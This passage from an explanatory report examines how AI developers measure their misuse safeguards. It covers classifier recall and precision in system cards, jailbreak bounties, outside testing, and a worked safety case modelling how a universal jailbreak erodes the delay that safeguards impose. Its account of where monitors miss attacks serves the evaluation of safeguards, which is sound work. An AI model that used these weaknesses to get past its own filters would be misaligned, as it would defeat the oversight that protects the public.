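The loose labels raised the score for requests by about seven points and lowered the score for answers by more than two. By comparison, Liu and colleagues' method improved the average score by at most 1.8 points over the guard models it was built on. On requests, their largest model beat Qwen3Guard under strict labels and narrowly lost to it under loose ones. An operator whose rules for borderline content differ from the benchmark's could easily pick the wrong classifier.

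### What OpenAI has published about its monitors

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent reports both recall and precision for its two-stage biology filter. Most public descriptions of such filters omit at least one of these figures.

| Stage | What it looks for | Recall | Precision | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Any biology content | 96.0% | 73.7% | Examples meant to represent live traffic, with machine-made labels |
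| Reasoning monitor | Weapons help and risky dual-use content | 83.8% | 64.7% | Hard cases labelled by biology experts |

The fast classifier recognised 96% of biology content, most of which is presumably harmless, so the figure does not measure recall for dangerous requests. It also partly reflects OpenAI's choice of a threshold that would give a recall of at least 95%.

The 83.8% is closer to what an outsider wants to know, but the test set makes it hard to interpret. OpenAI included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, along with borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. Recall is probably higher on straightforward requests for weapons help, and it could be much lower on undiscovered jailbreaks.

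Operators can't get the recall of the whole system by multiplying the two recall figures, which gives about 80%. The figures come from different test sets, and the 4% of biology content that the topic classifier misses may contain few dangerous requests or many. The 64.7% precision also doesn't apply to live traffic, which has a different mix of easy, borderline and harmful exchanges.

OpenAI also reports "system reliability" above 99.9% for both stages. If this means that each stage worked on more than 99.9% of exchanges, either stage could still have left up to 10,000 in every 10 million unchecked. A published count of unchecked exchanges would be clearer.

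The March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes a similar two-stage monitor for cybersecurity but doesn't give its recall or precision. It does report how well the model itself follows the rules. On real conversations with identifying details removed, 97.8% of the model's responses were acceptable, and on synthetic ones, 98.7% were. OpenAI warned that these difficult examples don't represent ordinary use.

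It chose some of those examples from conversations that a classifier had flagged. That is a good way to collect hard cases for the model, but it would be a bad way to test the classifier, because flagged conversations don't include any that the classifier missed.

OpenAI's headline figure for Astra also measures the model. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes in the system card that it built its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse. If the same is true of the cyber set, the gap exaggerates Astra's advantage against new attacks.

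Another test in the card is more realistic because the attacker can read each answer and change tactics. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. An operator could report results for its whole system in the same way, with the classifiers switched on.

### What outside testers can establish

A company that tests its own filter chooses the attacks, grades the results and decides what to publish. Outside testers have less reason to be lenient, but their tests measure different things.

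Paid bounties can prove that a filter can be bypassed and give a rough idea of how much work that takes. They can't measure recall, since nobody knows what share of real attacks the hunters' ideas represent. In its bounty for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI invited researchers or accepted their applications, then asked them to get through a series of steps using a single jailbreak strategy. This is a good test for a reusable jailbreak, but if the hunters find nothing, people OpenAI did not select might still succeed.

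Government institutes can bring more expertise and, sometimes, confidential information about the defence. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US institutes and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of their system, but they don't say what each of them found, and readers often face this problem. When the UK institute was new, techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the institute would keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publish only selected results. The institute did not intend its tests to certify systems as safe or unsafe. A developer's statement that an institute tested its model is therefore weak evidence about the filter unless it includes the result.

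Readers also need to know whether the filter was on. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested how much Astra knew about biology with OpenAI's production classifiers switched off, to find out what the model could do at its most capable. Irregular, a security company, measured how many hacking challenges Astra could solve. Such results show how dangerous a bypass might be, but not how likely one is. (SecureBio also examined refusals, using two versions with safeguards.)

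The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes how a developer could turn scattered tests into a case that others can judge. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they are sufficient, and plans regular reassessments. It then writes a justification based on all of this. The institute recommends that outsiders gather or assess some of the evidence, and sees value in publishing the justification with sensitive details removed.

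### A safety case, from claim to alarm

Engineers call such a justification a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, quotes a British defence standard that defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A developer can argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm or, if it isn't, that the safeguards prevent the harm.

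In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), a team that included staff of the UK institute, worked out an argument of the latter kind for an imaginary developer. Their central idea is to measure how much time the safeguards add to an attack instead of what share of attacks they catch. This avoids having to count missed attacks, but it creates other problems.

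The top claim is that the AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a set limit. Experts first narrow this down to one kind of attacker and one route to harm. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer then has to support several smaller claims:

- **The test requests are realistic.** Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps such a novice would need help with.
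- **The testers are at least as good as the attackers.** The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success and gives them at least the resources a novice would have.
- **The tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones.** Otherwise the test would overstate how long an attack takes.
- **The developer will respond in time.** It commits itself to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month of a warning.

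Each tester's results form a curve that shows how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them but lets them continue, because a real ban would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. It then adds to the tester's hours the time they would have needed to get a new account, which a separate team has measured.

A mathematical model turns the delay into an estimate of risk. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the average damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend. The expected damage per year is

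R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The safeguards change p(t). If a novice would make Q requests a day without safeguards, r answers take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards takes a further E(r) days, then

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Someone who has collected r answers has the same chance of success in both cases but takes longer to get there, and more people will have given up by then. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts what R would be if the assistant did not exist.

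Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Twenty people a year start an attempt, each needs 100 answers, and one in ten of those who get all the answers succeeds. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 50 days at two requests a day, and 30% of people persist that long, so there are 0.6 successful attacks a year. If the safeguards add 150 days, only 2% persist, and the figure falls to 0.04. If there would be 0.01 successful attacks a year without any AI assistant, the assistant adds 0.03. This is below the developer's limit of 0.05, so it can release the model.

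Then somebody posts a universal jailbreak online that cuts the extra time from 150 days to five. If 28% of attackers would persist for 55 days, the risk rises towards 0.56 attacks a year, more than ten times the limit. The rise takes time because anyone who uses the jailbreak still has weeks of work to do. In Clymer and colleagues' simulated example, the risk crossed the limit about three months after the safeguards had failed completely.

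Because a repair can take up to a month, Clymer and colleagues have the developer forecast the risk one month ahead and act as soon as the forecast crosses the limit. If the developer waited until the current estimate crossed the limit, the model would remain too dangerous while engineers worked on the repair. If the repair fails, the developer restricts access.

The three-month period starts when attackers get the jailbreak and the risk begins to rise, but the one-month response starts only when the developer learns of it. If the developer's testers take ten weeks to find the jailbreak, only about three weeks are left, which is less than the month needed for repairs. Testing therefore has to continue after launch. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests that a standing bounty could supply a continuous signal.

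Clymer and colleagues also propose that the developer search social media and black markets for jailbreaks and buy any priced below what a novice might pay, which by their definition could be nearly $30,000. FAR.AI's search for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 showed only that finding one would cost more than about $14,200, which doesn't rule out a cost that such a novice could afford.

The structure is the most useful part of this safety case, because a critic can see which claim to attack. Many of the claims, including the number of attempts and the time attackers will invest, rest on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. A developer that handles this uncertainty by always choosing the most pessimistic value may get so many false alarms that its staff stop taking them seriously.

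The argument also fits some dangers much better than others. It suits a novice with a long biological project, but it doesn't cover a skilled team, which might need far fewer answers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause great harm or when the harm follows quickly. Finding a single flaw in widely used software could meet both conditions, so a month would be far too long for some cyberattacks.

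In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. Those conditions could serve as warning signs if they were specific enough. But OpenAI publishes only a summary of its Safeguards Report for Astra and keeps the full report internal, partly because the details could help attackers.

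### What an outsider would need to see

An outsider cannot judge a filter by a single number, because an operator can improve almost any measure by making another worse. The table lists the most useful measures and what the two companies' main reports on their filters provide for each.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of live traffic flagged | 0.05% of requests in a shadow deployment, and under 5% of sessions on Fable 5 at launch | Not given for the ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.4 monitors |
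| Share of flags that are right | Not given for live traffic | 64.7% on hard biology cases for ChatGPT agent |
| Recall on known attacks | 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts flagged on Fable 5 | 83.8% on hard biology cases for ChatGPT agent, none for GPT-5.4's cyber monitor |
| Estimated misses in live traffic | Not given | Not given for either monitor |
| Effort needed for a bypass | Hours and queries in its bounties | Astra's resistance to repeated attacks, without the classifiers |
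| Point at which the operator must act | Draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks | Promise to document when its justification would lapse |

A recall figure is useful only if outsiders know who chose the attacks, how many there were and whether the classifier had trained on similar ones. For flags, they need to know whether the operator counts requests, sessions or people, and whether independent reviewers judged the flags. Both companies should also report outages and the share of wrong blocks that reviewers reverse, a figure neither publishes.

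The most serious gap is the lack of published estimates of how many harmful exchanges the classifiers miss in live use. Either company could publish how many harmful exchanges each of two different detectors found, how many both found, and the resulting estimate of misses, without revealing any conversations or how the detectors work. The estimate would probably be too low, because the detectors would share some blind spots, but a poor result would still be informative. If it implied a recall of only 60%, the true recall would probably be even lower.
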